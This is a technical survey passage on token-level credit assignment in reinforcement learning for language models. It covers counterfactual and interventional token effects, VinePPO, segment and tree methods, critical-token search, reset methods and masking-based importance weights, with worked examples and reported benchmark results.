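State outside the text matters most when a model uses tools. In Zhang's hidden-coin example, an extreme case, the coin determines the action and can also affect what each action would achieve, so ignorability fails. Zhang concludes that no method using only the text, the action and the reward can determine even the sign of the action's effect.

An experiment would distinguish the two possible worlds. If we force action 1 whatever the coin shows, it succeeds every time in one world and half the time in the other. Forcing action 0 reverses these rates.

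Zhang also states when such an experiment works. We restore the complete state before the action, then run the actual action and the alternative separately from that state. Both runs must use the same continuation policy, time horizon, verifier and rules for random noise, and both actions must be possible and mean the same thing in each run. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those rules. If the model edits files, we must restore the files as well as feed the transcript back into the model.

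On this basis, Zhang sorts claims about credit into four tiers of evidence:

| Tier | What supports the claim |
|---|---|
| Restored-interventional | Someone restored the state and ran the alternatives |
| Observational-causal | Existing records, with an explicit case for ignorability and positivity |
| Model-relative counterfactual | A model's simulation of what the alternative would have done |
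| Predictive or proxy | A value network, judge or probability ratio that nobody has calibrated against real continuations |

A method in the lowest tier may still be useful for training, but the tiers limit what its developers can claim about causes. For a single response without tools, there is a strong case for placing ordinary samples from a shared prefix in the observational-causal tier, since the sampler randomizes the tokens. A value network trained on the same samples does not automatically belong in that tier, because it may have pooled different prefixes.

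### Compared with what, and continued by whom?

"The effect of this token" is still not a complete description of a quantity. It depends on a reference token, meaning the alternative or mixture of alternatives we compare against. In the geometry problem, the effect of "cosine" on the success probability is:

- +0.15 compared with the model's average choice, including "cosine" itself
- +0.25 compared with the model's average choice when it writes something else
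- +0.05 compared with "sine"
- +0.45 compared with the remaining words

All four numbers are correct, but the policy gradient uses the first, the advantage. It always equals the second number multiplied by the probability of writing something else, here 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15.

A token can be essential to the answer and still have a tiny advantage if the model is nearly sure to write it. Suppose the model writes a certain minus sign 99% of the time, and leaving it out would reduce the success probability by 50 percentage points. The advantage of the minus sign is only 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005, so making it more probable would barely raise the success probability. A method that identifies essential tokens and a method that estimates advantages should therefore disagree about the minus sign, and both would be right because they measure different things.

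A token's effect also depends on which policy generates the continuation. An elegant first step does little to help a model that cannot complete the argument. These effects therefore change as training changes the model. Pan and colleagues studied this on a simplified version of the video game Breakout and found that advantages changed less between updates than action values did. They expect less stability in tree-shaped environments, where different actions lead to entirely different branches. Text generation has this structure, since two different prefixes never become the same prefix again. An estimate of a token's credit may therefore go out of date fairly quickly.

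### Total and direct effects

Suppose a response computes a side length of 7 at token 900, repeats it at token 1,200 and uses it in the final line. We can measure the effect of changing the first 7 to an 8 in two different ways.

To measure the total effect, we delete everything after the change and have the model regenerate it. The model might carry the 8 through to a wrong answer or correct the mistake. If the success probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the total effect is −0.6.

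To measure the direct effect, we keep the later text unchanged and recompute the probability of the original answer. The later text still contains a 7, so the model can copy the value from there, and the answer's probability might fall only from 0.99 to 0.97, a direct effect of −0.02. Someone who saw only this number might conclude that the calculation at token 900 was filler.

*Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* describes two kinds of direct effect. A controlled direct effect holds the intermediate variables at chosen values, while a natural direct effect lets them take the values they would have had without the treatment. Keeping the later text of one recorded response gives a controlled direct effect for that text. Averaging this measurement over many later texts sampled after the original token gives a natural direct effect.

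In general, the total effect of changing a token is not the sum of its direct effect and its indirect effect through the later text. Pearl shows in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. The simple sum holds only if reversing the change exactly reverses the direct effect, which is doubtful in text because several tokens may carry the same information.

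The advantage in the policy gradient corresponds to the total effect, because Q and V both let the model rewrite the rest of the response. Direct effects take less compute to estimate because they require no new text, but they measure something different from the advantage. They also make the model read combinations of text it might never have written, such as a calculation that gives 8 followed by text that assumes 7.

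### Fresh or shared randomness

When we change a token and generate the rest again, the new text differs from the old both because the token is different and because the random draws in sampling are different. A counterfactual keeps those draws the same, so any difference comes from the changed token.

Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that says its favorite color is blue and adds, "It is the color of the sea." If we replace "blue" with "purple" and sample the rest with new noise, the model might thank the user for asking. If we instead reuse the original sampling noise, it might continue, "It is the color of lavender."

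The Gumbel-max method keeps the sampling noise separate from the model's probabilities, which lets us reuse the noise. It adds a separate random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to each token's log-probability and selects the token with the highest total. This samples tokens exactly according to the model's probabilities. To replay a response with a changed token, we recompute the log-probabilities on the changed text, add the same random numbers, and again select the highest total.

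The replay tends to preserve the original choices. Suppose the sampler chose token A, which had probability 0.6, over token B, which had 0.4. If the change raises A to 0.7, the replay always chooses A again. If the change lowers A to 0.5, the replay keeps A in five cases out of six. Chatzi and colleagues note that top-p sampling does not guarantee this stability.

They record the state of the random number generator during the original generation, which takes little memory. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to work backwards from the text when nobody recorded the noise. At each position, their algorithm draws a winning total for the token the model generated, then draws totals for all the other tokens, capped at that value. Subtracting the log-probabilities leaves noise that could have produced the text.

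Counterfactuals depend on an assumption that no experiment can check. Suppose a response succeeds half the time after "So" and half the time after "Thus". With one sampler, the same later noise always gives the same result after both words, so the choice of word never matters. With another, noise that gives success after "So" always gives failure after "Thus", and the reverse, so the word decides whether each response succeeds. Both samplers produce a success rate of 50% after either word. Ravfogel and colleagues note that, in general, two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention but different counterfactuals. They choose Gumbel noise because it is simple and has long been used in theories of choice.

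This matters less for training than it might seem to, because the policy gradient averages over responses, and the average of the counterfactuals equals the effect of the intervention. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, prove this equality for their own method and argue that any well-defined method should have it. Shared noise therefore leaves the expected effect unchanged, but it can change the variance. It reduces the variance only when it makes the two runs tend to succeed or fail together. In the example with "So" and "Thus", the difference in reward between two runs has a variance of 0.5 with independent noise, 0 with shared noise under the first sampler, and 1 with shared noise under the second.

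Reusing the same sampling noise probably doesn't keep long responses comparable. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, then replayed unrelated sentences with the recovered noise. Even in continuations of at most 25 tokens, the edit distance between the original and the replay was around 10–15%. They observe that small differences in token choice accumulate rapidly. After several thousand tokens, the two runs may have little in common because the same random numbers now apply to unrelated words.

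Pona and colleagues identify a related problem. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront the lion. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to pick 2 again, even though the cautious choice now has a different number. They propose holding the action's meaning constant, such as its cautiousness, instead of the token.

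### When feedback can stand in for an intervention

Computing interventional credit for every candidate token at every prefix would require an enormous number of continuations. Some training methods use a score that takes much less computation. They show the model feedback on its response, such as test results or a reference answer, and recompute each token's probability with the feedback in view. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the feedback to its probability without it. Shen, Huang and colleagues, whose CREDIT method adjusts scores of this kind, work out when such scores would rank tokens in the same order as interventional credit.

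If the two sets of probabilities are consistent with a single joint distribution over responses and feedback, the score measures how much the token raises the probability of the feedback. Interventional credit measures how much it raises the probability of success, so the two can differ whenever feedback and success differ.

The next assumption is that the feedback depends on the token only through success. Given the prefix and whether the response succeeded, the choice of token must tell us nothing more about the feedback. Let p be the success probability after the token, q₁ the probability of this feedback after a success, and q₀ its probability after a failure. Then:

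P(feedback | token, prefix) = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) · p

If q₁ is greater than q₀, the right-hand side rises with p, so the scores rank the candidate tokens at a prefix in the same order as interventional credit does. If the feedback can occur only after a success, q₀ is zero, so q₁ cancels out of the ratio and the score equals the interventional credit.

We can try this on the geometry problem:

| Next word | Interventional credit | Score with q₁ = 0.8, q₀ = 0.2 | Score with q₁ = 0.8, q₀ = 0 |
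|---|---|---|---|
| "cosine" | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.22 |
| "sine" | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| anything else | −0.69 | −0.39 | −0.69 |

Imperfect feedback shrinks the scores but preserves their order. The order would reverse if q₀ were greater than q₁, for example if the feedback were an error message that usually follows a failure.

The result compares candidate tokens at one prefix. It does not identify which positions in a response mattered most, because q₁ and q₀ can change from prefix to prefix. This is a serious limitation for training meant to find the decisive step among thousands.

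The assumptions also exclude some common kinds of feedback. A reference answer is the same whether the response succeeds or fails, so q₁ equals q₀ and the result does not apply. Test output can be too detailed to meet the assumptions. If an error report repeats a function name, conditioning on the report makes that name more probable in the response, even if the name had no effect on success.

Exact equality requires something like a bare verdict that the response was correct. Shen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the feedback in their experiments takes this form, and they leave an empirical test of the ranking result to future work. They checked one consequence of the assumption that the two sets of probabilities are consistent with each other, using the answer letters of 100 multiple-choice questions per model. It held within a small tolerance on all 100 questions for Qwen3-8B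 and on 80 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The check covers only the token that states the answer, where feedback containing the answer is easiest to use, so it provides no evidence about tokens in the middle of the reasoning.

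## How can a token's effect be measured by re-running the model from that point?

A language model can resume from any point in its own text. We give it the problem and the first part of a response, and it continues as if it had just written them. This is a rare convenience in reinforcement learning, where most simulated environments can only restart from the beginning. It makes the basic experiment simple:

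1. Cut the response just before the token of interest and keep the prefix.
2. Keep the token the model wrote, or put a different one in its place.
3. Sample K continuations from there, each running to a final answer.
4. Check the answers. The fraction that are correct estimates the success probability.
5. Do the same for the text we want to compare with, and subtract.

Here is the geometry problem again, with K = 8. In the original response, the next word was "cosine".

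| Text before the continuations start | Correct | Estimated success probability |
|---|---|---|
| The prefix alone | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| The prefix and "cosine" | 6 of 8 | 0.750 |
| The prefix and "sine" | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |

The first two rows are neighbouring cut points in the original response. Their difference, +0.125, estimates the advantage of "cosine", whose true value in this example is +0.15. The last two rows also differ by +0.125, which estimates the effect of "cosine" compared with "sine". The true value of that effect is +0.05. With only eight continuations, chance can easily shift either estimate by more than the effect itself. Both effects are total effects, because the model rewrites everything after the cut.

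We could also look for the best repair, the next step that would help most. Suppose the model draws an extra line in the triangle 1% of the time, and succeeds 95% of the time when it does. Making it draw the line would raise the success probability from 0.60 to 0.95, but if we sampled eight ordinary continuations, usually none would include the line.

### VinePPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues built this procedure into training with VinePPO, which they released in 2024 and published in 2025. VinePPO is PPO without the value network. At each cut point it samples K continuations, η₁ to η_K, and computes:

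V̂(sₜ) = (1/K) · Σₖ R(ηₖ)

Â(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ · V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

R is the final reward of a continuation. The reward r for an action is zero until the response ends, and the discount γ is 1, so the estimated advantage is the difference between the estimated values at two neighbouring cut points. At the end of the response, the actual reward replaces V̂(sₜ₊₁) because no estimate is needed. VinePPO trains the model only on the original response and discards the continuations after counting the correct ones.

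For any K, even 1, these estimates give the right policy gradient on average. A larger K makes them less noisy.

Measuring every token would take too many continuations, so VinePPO re-runs the model only from the boundaries between reasoning steps and gives all the tokens in a step the same advantage. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, each line is a step. On MATH, steps end at line breaks or at punctuation outside formulas, and VinePPO splits steps longer than 100 characters where possible, at a point such as an equals sign.

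VinePPO therefore estimates the value of each step and gives every token within a step the same credit. This is correct on average, for the same reason that uniform credit over a whole response is, provided that the text before a step boundary determines where the boundary falls. But it does not show which token in the step mattered.

The estimates often look sensible. In one problem, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the task is to find g(4). The model set out to compute f(4) instead of finding the x for which f(x) = 4, and that step got −0.6. In another response, two steps that completed a square got +0.2 and +0.5. A third response added two fractions correctly, yet one step got −0.3 and the next got +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that neither step was meaningfully wrong or insightful. Sampling noise could produce this pattern, because a low estimate at one cut point lowers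 the credit of the step before it and raises the credit of the step after it.

### How well did the value network do?

To test PPO's value network, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations at each step of responses from DeepSeekMath 7B. They used the success rate at each step as ground truth, since it approximates the true probability of success.

A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the ground truth. The value network's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70–90% of the time throughout training. Accuracy that high is possible only if most of the prefixes had success probabilities close to 0 or 1. With nine continuations, VinePPO's default, an estimate can be 4/9 or 5/9 but nothing in between, so it can never be within 0.05 of a true probability of 0.5.

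A second test checked whether the network could at least rank alternatives. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from a shared prefix and recorded whether the network gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the network did little better than the one-in-five success rate of guessing, while VinePPO picked out the best step with high accuracy.

This network was well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions explained 70–90% of the variation in true values across the experiments. A network could reach that level by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, without learning which of two next steps is better. The trained network's errors also grew as the response went on, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the network memorizes the early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalizes poorly to the more varied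 later ones.

### Results against PPO and GRPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and GSM8K. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and the gap was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. It also had higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy, so it seems to have generalized better from the training problems.

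Each training step took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer of them to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| Model | Seconds per step, PPO | Seconds per step, VinePPO | Reduction in steps | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

These timings compare VinePPO only with PPO, so they do not show how long VinePPO would take to overtake GRPO. On the smaller model, accuracy improved as K increased from 1 to 3 to 9 continuations. Training with a larger K also reached a given accuracy sooner, although each step was slower.

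Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gap to value estimation, since they kept the other settings the same. But they ran PPO with λ = 1, which had worked best in their tuning. At that setting the value network supplies only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. VinePPO also averages over several continuations, while PPO relies on a single final reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that less noisy credit helps, but we can't determine from it how much of the gain comes from avoiding the value network's errors.

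### Fewer cuts: segments

The responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, considered VinePPO impractical for long responses and proposed a more general method, SPO, which estimates the value of segments that can start or end anywhere in a response, even in the middle of a step.

Its version for short responses, SPO-chain, places cuts where the success probability is likely to change. It marks every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9, then cuts after every fifth marked token. In one example, the problem described 24 maple trees at $300 each, but the model multiplied 600 by 300. The error began at the 6, which was one of the marked low-probability tokens.

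On GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, SPO-chain reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. It also beat VinePPO with less generation time. Cutting after every second marked token raised accuracy only slightly, while cutting after every hundredth gave much worse results. This suggests that segments much longer than a single token can capture most of the benefit of finer credit.

SPO-chain also uses a mask that limits updates to the marked tokens, which complicates the comparison. When Guo and colleagues removed this mask, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 55.0%. Adding the mask to ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%, closing most of the 11-point gap between the two methods without any re-running.

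The mask can also bias the update, as can other weights that depend on the sampled token. For example, if the model writes "So" with probability 0.95 and "Thus" with probability 0.05, only "Thus" gets credit. The accuracy gains suggest that this bias did little harm here, and Guo and colleagues think the mask may reduce overfitting.

### Shared continuations: trees

VinePPO and SPO-chain discard the continuations they use for measurement. SPO-tree, the version of SPO for long responses, also trains on them. The model writes six first segments, continues each one in six ways, and continues each of those in six ways to the end, producing 216 complete responses to one problem. The value of a segment is the average reward of the responses that contain it. Its advantage is its value minus the average value of the six segments that share its starting point.

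Guo and colleagues used SPO-tree to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH, with at most 4,096 tokens of context. They then tested it on 500 MATH problems with different limits:

| Context limit at test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's advantage over GRPO nearly vanishes when the model is allowed enough tokens, so SPO-tree seems mainly to have taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens. SPO-tree used the mask in this experiment and GRPO did not, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the tree.

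Like GRPO's groups, a tree produces no gradient when its responses are all correct or all wrong. *CATPO* (2026) points out this problem in TreeRPO, another tree method, where the compute used to generate such a tree is wasted.

*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) handles the shared text differently. In one of its tests, each tree branches once, at the midpoint of a response. Tokens before the branch receive the average reward of all the branches, and tokens after it receive the reward of their own branch. With 16 branches, each branch's tokens are weighted by one sixteenth, so the extra sampling doesn't give the second half of the response more weight. The treatment of the first half is one of the safe changes described earlier.

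### TEMPO, a tree without extra sampling

An ordinary group of responses already forms a tree, because some of them begin with the same words. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use this in a method called TEMPO. It estimates V(s) as the average reward of the responses in the group that share prefix s, and gives each token the advantage

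[ R − mean(R) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ] / std(R)

The first difference is GRPO's credit. The second is nonzero only where responses diverge, because elsewhere the same responses share both prefixes. TEMPO sets no tokens and samples no continuations from chosen prefixes, so its estimate is observational. It avoids the usual confounding because it compares responses that share a prefix.

With Qwen3-4B, TEMPO scored 91.0% on MATH, compared with 87.6% for GRPO. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, TEMPO scored 79.2% and GRPO scored 76.1%. TEMPO reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on MedQA.

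A small example shows what the extra term does. Six responses share a prefix. Four continue with "cosine", and three of those are correct. Two continue with "sine", and both are wrong. The value is 0.5 before the choice, 0.75 after "cosine" and 0 after "sine". Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the credit adds up as follows:

| Next word | Net credit from GRPO | Net credit from the extra term |
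|---|---|---|
| "cosine" | 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1 | 4 × 0.25 = +1 |
| "sine" | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 |

The two columns are the same because the value after a word, multiplied by the number of responses that chose it, is the number of those responses that were correct. Before clipping, the extra term therefore doubles GRPO's push wherever the whole group shares a prefix. Where only some of the responses share the prefix, the term adds a similar push, with the average reward of those responses as the baseline.

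TEMPO thus puts more weight on early tokens, where responses still overlap, and gets a better baseline for some of them. Once a response is alone on its branch, it receives ordinary GRPO credit. The gains may be real, but comparing TEMPO with a version of GRPO changed only to give shared tokens more weight would help explain them.

### Searching for the decisive tokens

If only a few tokens in a response matter, we can search for them instead of measuring every step.

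In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the point in a wrong response after which the model almost never reaches the correct answer. They sampled 64 continuations after each token. A critical token is the first one after which none of the 64 is correct, provided that the success rate stays below 5% after every later token. In one response the critical token was "owed", and making the model write an alternative such as "paid" greatly improved its chance of answering correctly.

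They found critical tokens in all 100 wrong responses they examined from MATH and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K. This is expected, because continuations almost never succeed once a model has written a wrong final answer. On MATH, 87 of the 100 critical tokens were not the tokens that human annotators had marked as the error, and 56 came before it. Apparently, this model's chance of reaching the right answer can fall to near zero before the response contains anything a person would call a mistake.

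Next, they banned the critical token and let the model choose another token. About 30% of single continuations then succeeded, and for over 90% of the problems at least one of 64 did. Some improvement follows from the definition, since the text before a critical token must have led to at least one success in 64, but 30% is far above that minimum. In *Finding the Cracks* (2026), which uses a related method, replacing the identified tokens improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

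The 30% overstates the size of the token's advantage, because banning a token compares it only with the model's other choices. The definition can also miss the token that lowered the success rate most. If one token cuts the rate from 60% to 3% and a later one cuts it from 3% to zero, the later token is the critical one under this definition.

Sampling 64 continuations after every token takes too much compute for a large training set, so Lin and colleagues replace it with an observational estimate. They train one copy of the model on correct responses and another on wrong ones, then look for tokens to which the second copy assigns a much higher probability than the first. On GSM8K, this took as little as 0.002% of the compute that sampling required.

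The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, uses a faster method called pivotal token search. It estimates the success probability at the start and end of a response. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the search splits the response and repeats the test on each part, until it reaches single tokens. If a 1,000-token response has only one large change in success probability, the search can find it with about a dozen cut points.

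The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. If one word raises the success probability from 0.4 to 0.7 and a later word in the same segment lowers it back to 0.4, the segment looks unimportant and the search stops there. The search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the success probability moves almost steadily in one direction and the estimates are accurate.

In an example from the report, GPT-4o starts a MATH problem with a 0.31 probability of solving it. The word "negative", which has a 31% probability at that point in the response, sharply raises the probability of success. Soon afterwards, the token "(a)", which has a probability of only 12%, lowers it again. Many other tokens in the response were just as improbable but made little difference, so an improbable token is not necessarily pivotal.

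Phi-4's developers turned such tokens into pairs for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one text to another. Each pair has the same prefix, with one next token that raises the success probability and one that lowers it, so it targets the effect of one token against one alternative. Using the whole GPT-4o response as a good example would also have rewarded "(a)", and rather strongly, because "(a)" was improbable.

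Tokens that lower the success probability are often not errors. In one algebra problem, multiplying both sides by each denominator separately was as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied.

### Going back to the mistake

Reset methods return to an earlier point in a failed response, try again from there, and train on the new attempts. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, propose two versions. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks the point at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) asks the model where it went wrong. One round of training works like this:

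1. Prompt the model to write its reasoning in separate steps, and sample responses to a problem until one fails.
2. Set the failed response aside, and collect an ordinary group of four others.
3. Choose a step in the failed response. RRPO draws it at random. SRPO shows the model its numbered steps and asks for the first wrong one.
4. Keep the text before that step and sample four continuations from it.
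5. Compute GRPO-style advantages separately within the two groups, and update the model on both. The kept text in the second group gets no update.

In effect, this is GRPO with a later starting point. The method compares the four continuations only with one another, so it estimates the value of each whole continuation and still gives every token in it the same credit. SRPO chooses the starting point based on how the failed response turned out, but this doesn't bias the credit, because the continuations are newly sampled.

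Samanta and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealized version of the two methods. They call a prefix improvable if some next step has an advantage of at least τ. Let p be the share of prefixes that are improvable, H the number of steps and R_max the largest reward:

| | Samples needed | Guaranteed improvement in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random resets | proportional to 1/(τ²p²) | at least τ²p²/(8·H·R_max) |
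| Resets only to improvable prefixes | proportional to 1/τ² | at least τ²p/(16·H·R_max) |

If one prefix in ten is improvable, targeting those prefixes takes a hundredth of the samples that random resets take and guarantees five times the improvement. If more than half are improvable, targeting guarantees less improvement than random resets, though it still takes fewer samples. The theorem covers a single update and assumes an oracle that always recognizes an improvable prefix. SRPO instead relies on the model to identify its first mistake, which is a different and less reliable criterion.

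They trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems, with roughly eight responses per problem for every method. On ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, SRPO had the best result on seven with Qwen and six with OLMo. RRPO, which re-runs from an arbitrary point, was about as good as GRPO, so the benefit of re-running evidently depended on choosing the point well.

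These results are a little odd, though. Neither GRPO nor SRPO improved Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on olympiad problems, the kind it trained on. It scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. On commonsense questions, it scored 66.1% with GRPO and 80.6% with SRPO, and GRPO's result varied by about 17 points between runs. Better credit assignment for mathematical reasoning doesn't obviously explain this pattern. SRPO may have made training more stable, or taught the model something general about how to answer. SPO-tree, which Samanta and colleagues also tested, scored 25.1% on olympiad problems and 66.7% on commonsense questions, almost the same as GRPO.

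The coding results are easier to interpret. On 383 programming problems, with some of the tests held back for evaluation, SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO or RRPO. The researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, locate the first mistake in each failed response. About half of SRPO's resets went back to a point before the mistake. After those resets, at least one of four new attempts succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the mistake was still in the text.

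### Writing a repair and training on it

All the methods so far depend on the model finding a better continuation by itself. On very hard problems it may almost never do so. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, therefore have the model write a correction with a reference solution in front of it. Their method, Intervention Training, goes as follows:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
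2. It compares its response with the reference solution, identifies the first wrong step and writes a single replacement step.
3. The researchers discard replacements that contain the final answer, then sample 32 continuations from each of the others. They keep a replacement if at least one continuation succeeds.
4. They train the model to imitate the original text before the mistake, followed by the replacement step. They leave out the rest of the solution.
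5. They then train it with ordinary GRPO.

In a test on 235 problems, the trained model solved 202 at least once when the imitation data left out the successful continuations, and 111 when the data included them. Yang and colleagues think that imitating full solutions narrows what the model explores later.

They tested the repairs with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 334 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each:

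| Where the continuations start | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the wrong step | 0.0726% | 31 |
| After the original wrong step | 0.0713% | 29 |
| After a repair written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
| After a repair written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

The first two rows are almost identical, so by VinePPO's measure the wrong step had an advantage of practically zero. The model would almost always have failed anyway, so removing the step and letting it try again didn't help. A good repair, however, multiplied the success rate by about 22. A step's value can therefore be very different from the effect of its best repair, and on problems like these only the repair's effect provides much training signal.

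InT guarantees only that a repair helps at least once in 32 attempts, so it may not be the best repair. The repairs also depend heavily on the reference solution, and those written without it were about one-ninth as successful. The model therefore learns some information from the reference solution when it trains on the repairs, in addition to learning which of its own steps deserve credit.

After the full procedure, accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems with checkable answers, rose from 11.68% to 25.62%, but GRPO without the repairs reached 23.46%. The repairs account for only about 2 percentage points of the gain, which is equivalent to less than one problem, since the test used 40 problems that the researchers had selected by hand.

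Over the four test benchmarks, InT averages about 34.9 and GRPO alone about 32.0, a difference of about 2.9 points. Yang and colleagues report a larger difference, 33.72 against 28.26, because their averages include the score on the training problems. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions directly before GRPO was much worse, with 11.56% on IMO-AnswerBench, about the same as the untrained model. The reference solutions were evidently more useful for producing short corrections in the model's own words than as text to imitate.

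## What can be learned by masking or changing parts of a finished response?

Sampling new continuations is slow because a model writes one token at a time. Reading is much faster. Given a finished text, the model can compute the probability of every token in it in one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network. This makes a cheaper experiment possible:

1. Take a finished response and record the probability the model gives to its final answer.
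2. Change one part of the response, for example by covering a calculation with placeholder tokens, and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the changed text through the model once and read off the answer's probability again.
4. Use the difference as a measure of how much that part mattered.

Masking or changing part of a finished response requires no new sampling, so the result has no sampling noise. But the later text stays fixed, so this measures only the part's direct effect, while the policy gradient depends on its total effect, which includes its influence on the later text.

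Masking a calculation that the answer depended on may barely change the answer's probability if a later line repeats the result, as in the earlier side-length example.

Masking can also overstate how much a token matters. If a response copies a number from the problem and we mask the copy, the later text may stop making sense and the answer's probability may fall. But if the model had never written the copy, it could have taken the number from the problem when it needed it.

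### Counterfactual importance weighting

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, turned this experiment into a training method in February 2026. They started from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also gives every token in a response the same advantage, and added a weight for each token:

1. Find up to ten spans in the response by pattern matching. The patterns look for arithmetic expressions, intermediate calculations and sentence boundaries.
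2. Replace one span at a time with padding tokens, the blank symbols that software uses to bring texts to equal length. The padding is as long as the span.
3. Compute the span's importance, the drop in the answer's log-probability:

importance(s) = log P(answer | problem, reasoning) − log P(answer | problem, reasoning with s masked)

4. Rescale the scores within the response so that they run from 0 to 1, then map them to weights between 0.5 and 4. Tokens outside the spans get a weight of 1, and the answer gets 1.5.
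5. Multiply each token's advantage by its weight.

The "answer" in the formula is whatever the model wrote, right or wrong. In a wrong response, the most important spans are therefore those that most support the wrong answer, and the negative advantage penalizes them most. The weights depend on later text, so they can bias the average update.

Khandoga and colleagues trained three small models on GSM8K for 500 steps, with three random seeds each. They also tried two controls. One drew a random weight for each token, and the other inverted the importance scores so that the least important spans got the most weight. Test accuracy at the end was:

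| Model | Importance weights | Ordinary DAPO | Random weights | Inverted weights | p-value, importance weights against DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.3% | 0.002 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 0.125 |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.1 points mean 10 to 14 more correct answers on a test of 1,319 problems. Only the result for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant at the final step. For accuracy averaged over all of training, the p-values were 0.035 and 0.049 for the two Qwen models and 0.613 for Llama. All of the p-values, including those for the final step, come from just three pairs of runs.

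The extra forward passes made training 32% slower for Qwen3-1.7B, 43% slower for Llama3.2-3B and 74% slower for Qwen2.5-3B. On these short problems, each Qwen2.5-3B training step spent 36.4 seconds measuring importance, almost as long as the 42.4 seconds it spent generating responses.

Khandoga and colleagues argue that faster learning can make up for this, because the weighted runs reached DAPO's final accuracy after 100, 125 and 225 steps. That comparison probably overstates the speed-up, since DAPO itself was close to its final accuracy for much of the run. On Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, it averaged 85.3% over training and finished at 85.6%.

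The method did not help with programming. On MBPP+, a set of short coding problems, the best checkpoint scored 53.7% with importance weights and 54.2% without. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that a program works only if many parts are right at once, so no single span stands out. Their patterns also match arithmetic and would miss loops and conditionals.

### Which spans came out as critical?

Khandoga and colleagues examined 13,737 spans to see which kinds of text scored highly. They called the 10.9% of spans with scores above 500 critical. Chains of equations such as "x = y = z" appeared in 28.3% of critical spans but only 2.5% of low-scoring ones. Set-up phrases such as "let x denote" were rarer in critical spans (3.7%) than in low-scoring ones (10.1%). Spans in the middle third of a response scored highest on average.

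These scores are strangely large. By the formula, a score of 500 means masking the span makes the answer about 10²¹⁷ times less probable. An answer to a GSM8K problem is usually a few tokens long, and language models don't normally give so few tokens such a low probability. The reported scores may cover more text than the answer, or may have been rescaled.

One example lets us look at the scores line by line. A buffet has 36 dishes, some of which contain mango, and the problem asks how many of them Oliver can eat:

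| Line of the response | Importance |
|---|---|
| Break down the problem step by step | 387 |
| Total number of dishes: 36 | 172 |
| Dishes with mango salsa: 3 | 211 |
| Fresh mangoes: 1/6 × 36 = 6 dishes | 806 |
| Dishes with mango jelly: 1 | 183 |
| Total mango: 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 dishes | 646 |
| Oliver can pick mango out of: 2 | 148 |
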